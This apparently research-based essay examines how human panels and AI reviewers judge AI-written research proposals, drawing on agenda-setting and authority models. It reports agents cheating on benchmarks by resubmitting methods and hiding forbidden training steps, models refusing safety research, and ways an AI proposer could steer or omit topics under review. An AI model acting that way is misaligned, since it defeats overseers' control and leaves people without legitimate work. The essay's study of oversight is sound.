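In 2014, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same 166 papers. They reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted about 23% of the papers, and if they had chosen that share at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, and Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) reported a similar rate of disagreement.

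Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed up on the 2014 papers. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations. Among rejected papers that were eventually published elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. If the same is true of research proposals, the chemists could reliably discard the worst of the 30 but not pick the best five. They would also have less information than the conference reviewers, who could read the results.

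Grant reviewers also judge plans, and they may agree even less than the chemists do. Pier and colleagues (2018) collected 43 reviewers' assessments of 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. All the applications had eventually won funding, though, so they probably differed little in quality.

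A Dutch experiment by Simsek and colleagues (2024) suggests that panels may not rely much on the proposal. Half the panel members saw a CV and a full proposal, while the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Leaving out the full proposal made no detectable difference to their rankings. If the panel members relied mainly on the CV, panels that review AI proposals lose their main source of information, because all 30 proposals have the same author.

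### What TASTE measures

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement on AI-written proposals for AI safety experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, who had between six months and four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. They had 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. Pairs of researchers then spent an hour discussing their disagreements about each batch and revised their scores.

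Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, researchers agreed with people outside their own pair 49% of the time. Agreement rose only where researchers reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and these cases made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. The judgements worth keeping seem to be those made with strong confidence after discussion, so a panel could reasonably ask its members to record how sure they are.

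Baig and colleagues built their test from the clearest cases, keeping a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time, usually by comparing scores from two different people, one for each proposal. The estimate rises to 83% when they use only researchers who scored both proposals, but that covers just 50 of the pairs.

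The 77% therefore applies to choices that at least one researcher found easy. When the battery panel fills its fifth place from several proposals of similar quality, it should expect agreement closer to 53%.

Six minutes is also very little time to read a research plan, and a panel that spends two hours on each might do better. In the recorded discussions, 17% of the disagreements involved a researcher who had misread the proposal, and 9% involved someone who didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time would probably fix many of these. In another 23%, the researchers disagreed about questions that often only an experiment can settle, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. A further 21% came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success, which need not involve a mistake by anyone.

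Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so nobody knows whether the preferred ones were better. The ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they may share blind spots that lead them to the same bad choices. *TastyBench* sought a more objective standard by asking models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did poorly, but its developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

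Despite these limits, TASTE is useful for comparing people and models. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time when it could reason for longer, up from 48%. None of the other 18 models did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so skill at other tasks doesn't seem to carry over to predicting these researchers' preferences.

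The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since they judged alone and the researchers had talked to each other before settling on their preferences. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, although reviewers were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18. Those 18 pairs are the most like the battery panel's task, because the chemists are also comparing answers to one research goal.

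### How AI reviewers err

Judging whether an experiment could test its hypothesis at all should be easier than judging which of two proposals is better. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on the first question. They used a language model to extract the research plans, without the results, from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Its reviewers had already scored the papers for soundness. Ho and colleagues kept proposals where the reviewers broadly agreed and the average score was clearly high or low, which left 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

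With an ordinary prompt, the models approved an average of 92% of the sound proposals, but also 74% of the unsound ones. With a stricter prompt to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong, they approved only 36% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones.

Suppose the battery laboratory used such a model to screen its list, and ten of the 30 proposals were unsound.

| Prompt | Sound proposals approved (of 20) | Unsound proposals approved (of 10) | Share of approved proposals that are sound |
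|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.4 | 7.4 | 71% |
| Strict | 7.2 | 2.0 | 78% |

Without any screening, 67% of approved proposals would be sound. The ordinary prompt barely raises that share, and the strict prompt raises it but rejects almost two thirds of the sound proposals. These figures are averages, and models differed widely. Under the strict prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 approved 66% of sound proposals and 28% of unsound ones, while GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. A laboratory would need to test its own model and prompt on proposals with known faults before relying on the result.

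The models may have missed some flaws because they saw only the plans, while the conference reviewers saw complete papers. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 65% of those that the researchers considered unsound. This figure depends on individual opinions, because only one researcher judged each proposal, and the NeurIPS experiments suggest that a second researcher would often have disagreed.

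AI reviewers can also favour proposals written by AI. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) had one human expert and three AI models write a one-page plan for each of eight research projects. Four physicists, who did not know who had written each of the 32 plans, gave the human plans an average of 3.52 on a five-point scale and the AI plans 3.51. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the human plans 3.59 and the AI plans about 4.5, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave similar scores.

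The two AI reviewers also correctly identified every plan as human- or AI-written, whereas the physicists were right about 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. Claude gave the Claude-written plans the lowest average score of the three AI authors, so the results don't necessarily show that each model favoured its own work. A simpler explanation is that the scoring guide rewarded detailed lists of tools, timelines and ways to handle risks, which AI-written plans tend to include whether or not they are any good. The physicists may have discounted items that looked like padding. Nobody carried out the projects, so the AI reviewers may have been right, but a laboratory that lets chemists add their own proposals to an AI's list should be cautious about having another AI rank them.

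An October 2026 experiment found a weaker preference of the same kind. For *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 one-page proposals from student teams, some of which worked with AI. GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.13 points higher on average, but human reviewers scored the two groups the same. The teams with and without AI worked on the same question in only one of 20 cases, so the difference in GPT-4.1's scores could come from the questions.

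The same experiment shows that a model can give scores close to people's and still be a poor judge. A model that gave every proposal 3.5 out of 5, for example, would rarely be far from the human score, but its scores would be no help in choosing between proposals. GPT-4.1's scores differed from the human panel's average by 0.48 points on average, compared with 0.57 for individual human reviewers. But it picked the panel's favourite proposal for only 55% of the questions, compared with 70% for individual reviewers. Qwen 2.5 72B's scores differed from the panel's by 0.58 points on average, but its rankings had almost no correlation with the panel's.

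The human figures are somewhat inflated because each reviewer's own scores were part of the panel average. GPT-4.1 is also an old model. But for any AI reviewer, matching a panel's scores is different from matching its choices, and the choices matter more when the panel has five places to fill.

### Where trying an idea is cheap

Poor judgement matters much less when a laboratory can try every idea. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, each measured by existing benchmarks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score and proposed another.

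For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents took an average of six hours to beat the best human idea. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20%. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

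This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas on average. The researchers submitted theirs without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from each score. The agents also tried about 1,660 methods in total, including 163 for deception. If those 163 had been random draws from a bell curve, the best would be expected to score about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, even if no one had judged any of them in advance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct and treat it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks and refine the most promising methods.

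Another Anthropic project had a similar result on training a strong model without correct labels, a different problem where progress is easy to measure. Anthropic reports that its agents, at a cost of about $18,000, recovered 97% of the performance that correct labels would have provided.

Models also look much better at research judgement when they can see results as they go. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the outcomes, while a separate AI wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempt to reach the same score, though the 95% range for its advantage is wide, at 1.15 to 4.37 times. The problems were fixed in advance, so the study didn't test how well models choose what to study. It does help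 in interpreting the weak results on TASTE, because a model can be poor at predicting which plan experts will prefer and still be very good at improving a plan once results start to come in.

The battery laboratory can use this approach for only part of its work. Simulating how ions move through a material might take an hour, so the chemists could let the proposer simulate hundreds of candidates without judging each one. They can't do the same with cells that take weeks to make and test, and their judgement is most needed and hardest to check there. Peltz's two reasonable but unsuccessful targets for liver fibrosis are a small example.

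Tests that take few resources also need supervision. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid forbidden steps, such as training on benchmark data. The researchers also kept one benchmark per fault secret from the agents, to guard against methods that only worked on the benchmarks they were optimised for. The leading methods improved on the original models on the secret benchmarks too, for all ten faults.

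People still had to decide which benchmarks to use. Each fault had three to five benchmarks that the agents could optimise, so approving those would take far less reading than approving 1,660 methods. But a mistake in approving a benchmark affects every method that follows. If the chemists approved "lowest measured resistance" as the test but forgot to fix the temperature, hundreds of experiments would only yield better ways to heat the cell.

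## How much control a choice from a list gives

A panel only slightly better than chance will still improve the average quality of what it funds, but it will be very bad at keeping out every dangerous experiment. Simple models show how large this difference is, though each relies on assumptions that may not hold in a real laboratory.

### Picking good work

Suppose the proposals' worth and the panel's scores are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and that average worth rises in a straight line with the score. Measure both in standard deviations from the average proposal. A proposal that scores 2 then has an expected worth of 2ρ, where ρ is the panel's judging accuracy. If the panel funds the proposal it likes best out of n:

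expected worth of the best-looking proposal = ρ × m(n)

Here m(n) is the expected value of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact formula, n∫xΦ(x)ⁿ⁻¹φ(x)dx, where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. The value of m(n) is 1.16 for five proposals, 2.04 for 30, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

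Few reviewers know their own ρ, but a laboratory could calculate it by measuring how often they prefer the better of two randomly chosen proposals. If they do so in a fraction p of pairs, then ρ = sin(π(p − ½)), with the angle in radians. Lindskog, McNeil and Schmock (2001) proved in *Kendall’s Tau for Elliptical Distributions* that the underlying relationship holds for a family of distributions, including some in which extreme values are more common than in a bell curve.

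| Better proposal preferred | ρ | Worth of the best-looking of 30 | Average worth of the five best-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 53% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.53 | 1.08 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.04 | 1.45 |

A proposal worth 0.63 standard deviations more than average is better than about 74% of proposals, and one worth 1.53 more is better than about 94%. So a reviewer who is right 60% of the time is well worth having. But a reviewer who is right 77% of the time would do as well with three proposals as the 60% reviewer does with 30. Lengthening the list is a poor substitute for judging it better, because m(n) grows slowly. If the 60% reviewer read 1,000 proposals instead of 30, the expected worth of the choice would rise only from 0.63 to 1.00 standard deviations above average.

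A panel with 60 hours can also use the formula to choose between reading 30 proposals for two hours each and reading 100 for 36 minutes each. The longer list is better only if the faster reading lowers ρ by less than about 19%. If ρ is 0.50 at two hours per proposal, for example, it must be at least 0.41 at 36 minutes.

The gain will be smaller if the proposals resemble each other. If the 30 documents were three ideas in ten versions each, the panel would be choosing among three, and m would be 0.85 instead of 2.04. The standard deviation also varies from list to list, and if all 30 proposals are about equally good, even a perfect choice gains little.

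The formula requires accuracy about true worth on random pairs, so published agreement rates can't be used as values in the table's first column. The 60% and 77% match the figures for the best model and for human researchers on TASTE, but those figures measure agreement with researchers' preferences on unusually clear pairs.

Agreement can be higher or lower than accuracy. Suppose two equally accurate chemists prefer the same proposal 60% of the time. Their scores then have a correlation of about 0.31. If their errors are independent, this correlation equals ρ², so each has a ρ of about 0.56, which is better than the agreement rate suggests. If they agree only because both believe the same false theory, ρ could be zero. The Stanford study in which researchers carried out the ideas came closer to measuring ρ. At its estimate of 0.16 for human ideas, the highest-rated of 30 ideas would be worth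 0.33 standard deviations more than average, although the study was too small to rule out a ρ of zero.

### Why the winning proposal disappoints

A good choice usually turns out worse than the panel expected. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when the estimates are not biased towards optimism, because the proposal with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which every option is worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of three options will seem to be worth about 0.85, and the best of 30 about 2.

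Suppose the laboratory has 30 proposed coatings, which would lower resistance by 10% on average, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The panel estimates each reduction without general bias and chooses the coating with the highest estimate. If the panel's ρ is 0.75, the estimated reduction for that coating will be 21% and the actual reduction about 16%. If its ρ is 0.31, the estimate will be 36% and the actual reduction about 12.5%. A director who saw only the estimates would prefer the choice of a panel with the lower ρ.

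Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand. In this example:

corrected estimate = average + ρ² × (original estimate − average)

For the less accurate panel, ρ² is about 0.1, so the 36% shrinks to about 12.5%. If the panel judges every proposal equally accurately, the correction lowers expectations without changing the ranking of the proposals. It can change the ranking when some proposals are harder to judge. For example, an estimate of 15% for a familiar coating with a ρ² of 0.8 becomes 14%, while an estimate of 28% for an exotic glass with a ρ² of 0.2 becomes 13.6%.

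The correction is only as accurate as the figures for the average and ρ. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the correction could simply hide old mistakes in those figures. A laboratory with no record of past results would have to guess the figures, and might well be too pessimistic about new kinds of material.

### When more searching makes the choice worse

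When the panel's errors in judging proposals follow a bell curve, a longer list always improves the expected quality of its choice, even if only slightly. This stops being true if a few proposals fool the panel completely.

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 contains something that earns it a perfect score regardless of its worth, such as an impressive pilot result caused by a measurement error. On average, these proposals are as good as the rest. If the list contains any, the panel picks one of them at random. The panel judges all other proposals with a ρ of 0.75.

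| Proposals searched | Chance that at least one fools the panel | Expected worth of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 1.49 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The best length for this list is between 100 and 200 proposals. With 10,000, the panel would do no better than choosing at random. This can happen even if the panel reads fewer than 10,000, because the proposer may search through candidates before submitting any, and training on approval could make misleading proposals more common than one in 1,000.

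This is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when the law applies to a score that is the sum of true worth and an independent error. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed and extreme worth is sufficiently rarer than extreme error, the expected worth of proposals above a cut-off returns to the average for all proposals as the cut-off rises, because an extremely high score is almost always due to an extreme error. If the errors have very light tails and worth has no upper limit, expected worth keeps rising with the cut-off.

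El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed the same kind of sum and found cases in between. When worth has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential curve, raising the cut-off helps up to a point and then makes no difference. With power-law errors, where extreme values are much more common, higher scores can go with lower worth among the top proposals. They suggest that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can then be counterproductive. Under this rule, a panel choosing five proposals from 30, or 17%, would need a ρ of about 0.986. A panel with a ρ of 0.75 would discard only the worst 12% and choose among the rest by lot. This is a rough rule for a bad case, and it would be far too cautious for a panel whose errors followed a bell curve.

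Some evidence about which case is more realistic comes from Kwa and his co-authors, who examined two models that score chatbot answers in place of human raters. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, and a deliberate search for inputs with extreme scores found only modest scores. But the models were fairly small and the texts were short. Panels of chemists might make other kinds of error, especially if the proposer has learned from their past decisions. The tails of the proposals' actual worth also matter, because an extreme score is more likely to be deserved if a few proposals are breakthroughs worth hundreds of ordinary ones.

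Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of worth in practice. If errors do depend on worth, searching can be worse than choosing at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) examines such cases, including one in which the largest errors occur where true worth is low. In research, this could happen because weak ideas need the most embellishment. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI proposals with papers published in 2026, without being told which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and lagged furthest behind in expected success. A panel that gives marks for presentation therefore rewards the quality that least reveals these proposals' weaknesses.

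### Stopping harmful work

A panel that wants good research on average can tolerate some mistakes, but approving even one dangerous proposal may be unacceptable. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposals are harmful, and a reviewer catches 60% of those and wrongly rejects 10% of the rest. The reviewer then approves four harmful proposals and rejects 99 sound ones. Only six of the 105 rejections are justified, so scientists whose ideas are turned down could reasonably complain that most rejections are wrong.

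This review cuts the harmful share of approved proposals from 1% to about 0.45%. But if the reviewer's misses are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of the ten harmful proposals gets through. The reviewer would need about a 99% chance of catching each one to have a 90% chance of stopping all ten.

The reviewer could get there by being stricter, at a price. Suppose the reviewer gives each proposal a danger score, and that the scores of harmful and sound proposals follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The figures of 60% and 10% fix the distance between the curves, and lowering the score needed for rejection gives these results:

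| Harmful proposals caught | Harmful proposals approved (of 10) | Sound proposals rejected (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 99 |
| 90% | 1 | 396 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 778 |

How much a laboratory loses by using the strictest setting depends on how many proposals it can carry out. If it has money for only five, the 212 sound proposals that remain are plenty. If the reviewer's false alarms are unrelated to quality, the best-looking of 212 is worth only about 0.15 standard deviations less than the best-looking of 990 at a ρ of 0.31. If AI agents could carry out all 1,000 proposals, the laboratory would lose 778 useful projects at the same setting. At the original setting, and leaving aside the reviewer's time, the review is worthwhile if an average harmful project does more than 16.5 times as much damage as an average sound one does good.

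Adding a second reviewer has a similar trade-off. If either reviewer can veto a proposal and their errors are independent, an average of 1.6 harmful proposals get through instead of 4, but 188 sound proposals are rejected instead of 99. If the second reviewer trained in the same laboratory and misses the same dangers, the extra veto doesn't stop any more harmful proposals.

Resubmission weakens a veto even if the reviewer is just as careful each time. A harmful proposal that has a 40% chance of approval each time has a 78% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts, and a 92% chance in five. An AI can reword a rejected proposal in seconds. The laboratory should therefore record what it rejected and why, and treat a new version of a rejected proposal as the same case.

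### Setting the direction

A proposer that knows what the panel will accept can choose the proposals on the list to suit its own aims. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies this power in local referendums on public spending. An official who wants the largest possible budget makes a proposal, and the voters can only accept it or keep the status quo.

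Suppose the battery laboratory has ten benches, none of them working on glass electrolytes, and the panel would like four to be. Its satisfaction depends only on the distance from four, so zero and eight are equally bad. A lone proposer that wants as much glass research as possible can ask for eight, and the panel has no reason to refuse, because refusing would leave the number at zero. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that indifferent voters vote yes; otherwise the proposer could ask for slightly less.) The laboratory then does twice as much glass research as the panel wanted, even though the panel has a veto and understands the proposal perfectly.

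The worse the status quo is, the more power the proposer has. If two benches already worked on glass, the panel would refuse anything above six, and if four did, it would refuse any increase. The limit is eight minus the current number, when that number is four or less. Romer and Rosenthal use this to predict that Oregon school districts would spend more if they had a low fallback budget. State law tied the budget a district could raise without a vote to its 1916 tax base, so some districts would have had almost no money for schools unless voters approved a budget.

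They also warned that "zero-base" budgeting, which makes agencies justify each programme's whole budget from scratch, could strengthen the agencies it was supposed to restrain. Legislators may accept an inflated budget rather than lose an essential programme. A laboratory that stops all work each quarter until the panel approves a new agenda would put its panel in the same position. It would do better to have its own scientists write a reasonable plan that goes ahead if the panel rejects the AI's agenda.

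An approval process can also lock in a research direction. If eight benches are assigned to glass research this year and each year's plan carries over by default, the proposer can keep them there by proposing no change. Even if the panel would vote for a cut, it cannot do so unless someone else can propose one.

A panel that chooses from a list of 30 agendas may still have little control over how much work goes to glass. If one proposer writes all 30 and each gives glass between seven and a half and eight benches' worth of work, the panel's choice can change that amount by at most half a bench. The list might still look varied, because the agendas could differ in many other ways, such as the type of glass.

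A rival proposal changes the outcome. If someone else offers a plan with three glass benches, the panel will refuse any plan with more than five, because its ideal is four and five is as far from that as three. A rival that wants as little glass research as possible can answer a request for eight benches with an offer of one, which is closer to four. The first proposer then has to ask for fewer than seven, the rival has to offer more than one, and the offers converge on four.

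This depends on the rival's goal. A second proposer that also aims for as much glass research as possible has no reason to undercut the first, so the panel may still end up with eight. If its priority is having its own proposal chosen, as it might be for a company selling a competing system, it will undercut anyway. A second copy of the same model may offer no competition. Bisht and colleagues found that different models' ideas overlap, which suggests that a model from another company may not offer much either. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition to set the agenda would bring the outcome all the way to the voters' preference or leave the setter some power.

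The voting rule also affects how much a proposer can get. Suppose three chemists would ideally give glass research two, four and five benches respectively. If there is no glass research at present, they would accept up to four, eight and ten. A proposer that needs a majority can get eight, because two of them will agree. If all three have to agree, it can get only four. But a unanimity rule also lets one stubborn chemist block a plan that the other two rightly support.

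### Formal and real authority

The voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model know exactly what they are voting on. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) consider cases where the person in charge may not know exactly what they are deciding on. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. If a manager always follows an expert's advice, the manager has formal authority but the expert has real authority.

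In their model, a superior and a subordinate both try to find out what the possible projects are worth. If the superior succeeds, the superior picks the best project and can ignore the subordinate. If only the subordinate succeeds, the superior accepts the subordinate's recommendation. If neither does, nothing happens. Applied to the battery laboratory, the panel's expected benefit is:

P × B + (1 − P) × A × α × B − cost of investigating

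P is the chance that the panel learns what the projects are worth, A is the chance that the proposer does, and B is the benefit the panel gets from its own favourite project. The congruence between panel and proposer, α, is the share of B that the panel gets on average from the proposer's favourite.

If B is 100, P is 0.2, A is 0.9 and α is 0.6, the panel can expect 20 + 43.2 = 63.2 before the cost of investigating. It signs every approval, but it determines the choice only 20% of the time, while the proposer determines it 72% of the time. If the panel accepted everything without investigating, it could still expect 54. Investigating therefore adds 9.2, and if it costs more than that, the panel would do better to accept everything.

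Accepting advice blindly is sensible in Aghion and Tirole's model because they assume that the proposer's favourite never leaves the panel worse off than doing nothing, whereas a project the panel picked at random could be very bad. They note that the conclusion changes if the recommended project may be harmful. Suppose 95% of an AI's recommendations have a benefit of 1 and the other 5% do damage of 30. The average is 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55, so a panel that can't tell them apart should reject them all. If the proposer can supply evidence that others can check, the panel should accept a recommendation only with proof that the project is not one of the harmful ones.

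A better proposer also weakens the panel's reason to investigate. Each percentage point added to P is worth (1 − αA)B/100, or 0.46 in the example. If α rose to 0.95, each point would be worth only about 0.15. The panel would reasonably read less, since most of what it approved would be good, but reading less would make it harder to notice if the proposer's aims began to drift from its own.

Aghion and Tirole identify other conditions that move real authority to the subordinate. One is overload, when a superior has little time to understand each project because they oversee so many people. Another is urgency. In their model, a superior can delay a project to study it, but waiting loses part of the benefit. The sooner the benefit will end, the less time the superior spends studying the project, and if congruence is high enough, the superior approves it at once.

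They see an advantage in this loss of control for human organisations. Subordinates work harder to find good projects when they expect their superiors to leave the decision to them, so a company can benefit from keeping its managers a little overloaded. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, add that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top and a company can delegate only informally. Much as a boss can, the battery panel can promise to approve small experiments without close review and later change its mind, but by then it may no longer understand the experiments well enough to know when it should.

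### An AI without interests of its own

These models of authority and agenda-setting are about people who want things, such as larger budgets or better careers. An AI proposer may have no such interests, in which case some of the reasoning no longer applies. For example, managers might review their subordinates' proposals lightly to keep them motivated. A laboratory doesn't have this reason to review an AI's proposals lightly, because a program doesn't search less thoroughly after a panel rejects its ideas, unless someone trains it on those rejections.

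The agenda-setter result also holds only if the proposer adjusts its requests to what the panel will accept. An AI with a fixed leaning towards glass might ask for six benches whether the current number is zero or three. The panel would accept six over zero, even though six is not ideal, but would reject six if it already had three. The laboratory could test for strategic behaviour by describing different fallback plans to the proposer and checking whether it asks for more when the fallback is worse.

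The developer's choice of reward matters more than whether the AI has interests in any deeper sense. A proposer rewarded only for the panel's rating would ask for four benches, the number the panel likes best. If the developer also rewarded it for the amount of glass research done, and it needed only the panel's consent, training would push it towards asking for eight. The people behind the system can have interests too. A company that sells computing time might prefer a proposer that favours simulations, even if the proposer itself has no preferences.

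A model's leaning can affect research even when the model isn't acting strategically. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with certain safety research. Newer models may behave differently. A researcher whose request is refused at least knows about the refusal. If a proposer with the same reluctance left those topics off its list, the panel would see only 30 proposals on other topics and could not correct the omission by rejecting any of them.

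## Helping reviewers judge proposals they do not fully understand

Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, illustrates the reviewer's problem with an AI that designs a particle accelerator. The AI gives reasons for its design, but the people in charge can't follow the physics. They can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, they give up everything the AI could do that people can't follow. The battery chemists face a smaller version of this choice with the glass electrolyte, which might lower resistance by 30% for reasons they don't understand.

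A laboratory can ease the dilemma by helping its reviewers understand more before they decide. Some methods take only some of the reviewers' time, but the most demanding one also takes bench time.

### Splitting a proposal into claims

A chemist who can't judge the glass proposal as a whole may still be able to judge parts of it. Suppose it depends on five claims: the glass conducts ions well enough at 25 °C, the laboratory can make it without crystals forming, the glass doesn't react with the electrode, it stays in contact with the electrode during charging, and ten cells are enough to detect the effect. Different people can check different claims. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true and the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 0.9⁵, or 59%, which a reviewer could easily miss when reading the proposal as one fluent document.

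*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) automates this for published scientific claims. A language model rewrites a claim as a set of minimal conditions and marks the critical ones. A second model compares each condition with the evidence and labels it as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. The system treats a claim as refuted if the evidence contradicts any critical condition, and accepts it only if the evidence supports all of them. It can also decline to answer when its confidence is low, which greatly reduced errors among the answers it gave.

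The strict rule needs adjusting for new research. Almost every interesting proposal has a condition without evidence, because the purpose of the experiment is to get that evidence. A panel could treat a condition that the evidence contradicts as grounds for rejection, and require the experiment to test any condition that lacks evidence.

Models did all the checking in that study, and the evidence on human reviewers is discouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing it was usually but not always right, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of checking questions written by GPT-4, such as what a particular Lojban word means. This half got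 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for the other half and 75% for GPT-4 alone.

The checking questions may have been the problem. Experts thought only about 40% were likely to steer a non-expert's research in a useful direction. A newer model might write better ones, but whoever writes the list still decides what people check. To get the hot test cell approved, a proposer could list five true claims about the cell and leave out the temperature. The chemists should therefore write down their own conditions before they see the AI's.

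Experts can also help when they know only that a particular answer is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgements to estimate an AI's accuracy on tasks beyond any single expert. Suppose the proposer repeatedly has to pick one of four possible causes of a fault, and each time an expert rules out one of the three wrong causes at random. The expert will rule out a wrong pick one time in three on average, so if the expert rules out the proposer's pick in 10% of cases, the proposer must be wrong in about 30%. The panel can use this estimate to judge how far to trust the proposer in general, but not whether to fund the glass.

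### Forecasts that the laboratory scores later

Reviewers can also put a probability on a specific result, such as a 70% chance that a coating lowers resistance by at least 10% at 25 °C. The Brier score measures the accuracy of this forecast as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. If the coating meets the 10% threshold, the reviewer scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it doesn't, 0.7² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Over time, the laboratory learns whose forecasts deserve more weight.

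A laboratory needs about 190 yes-or-no forecasts to tell a reviewer who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing, if it wants an 80% chance of noticing the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With one forecast per experiment and 20 experiments a year, this takes almost ten years. The chemists could speed it up by making several forecasts about each experiment, but they still could not check their forecasts for rejected proposals. The same limitation applies to an AI predictor.

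Reviewers' stated confidence can be useful before they have a track record. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific topic. Most of them read a debate between two AI models before giving a final answer. In the two groups pooled for this analysis, people were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, but 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A panel could act on its confident judgements and spend its remaining time on the others.

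### Voting and discussion

Panels usually deal with a difficult proposal by discussing it. In TASTE, discussion did not bring reviewers into closer agreement with people outside their own pair, and Carro and colleagues found no benefit either. In their study, groups of two to four people spent up to ten minutes discussing a debate they had read, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

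Combining individual answers into group decisions by counting votes worked better. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers weighted the votes by confidence.

Majority voting can make a panel more accurate than its individual members. If three people each have a 57.6% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right 61% of the time. But if each has only a 41.3% chance, the majority is right 37% of the time. Voting therefore makes a panel less accurate when most of its members share a false belief, such as too much faith in a fashionable theory.

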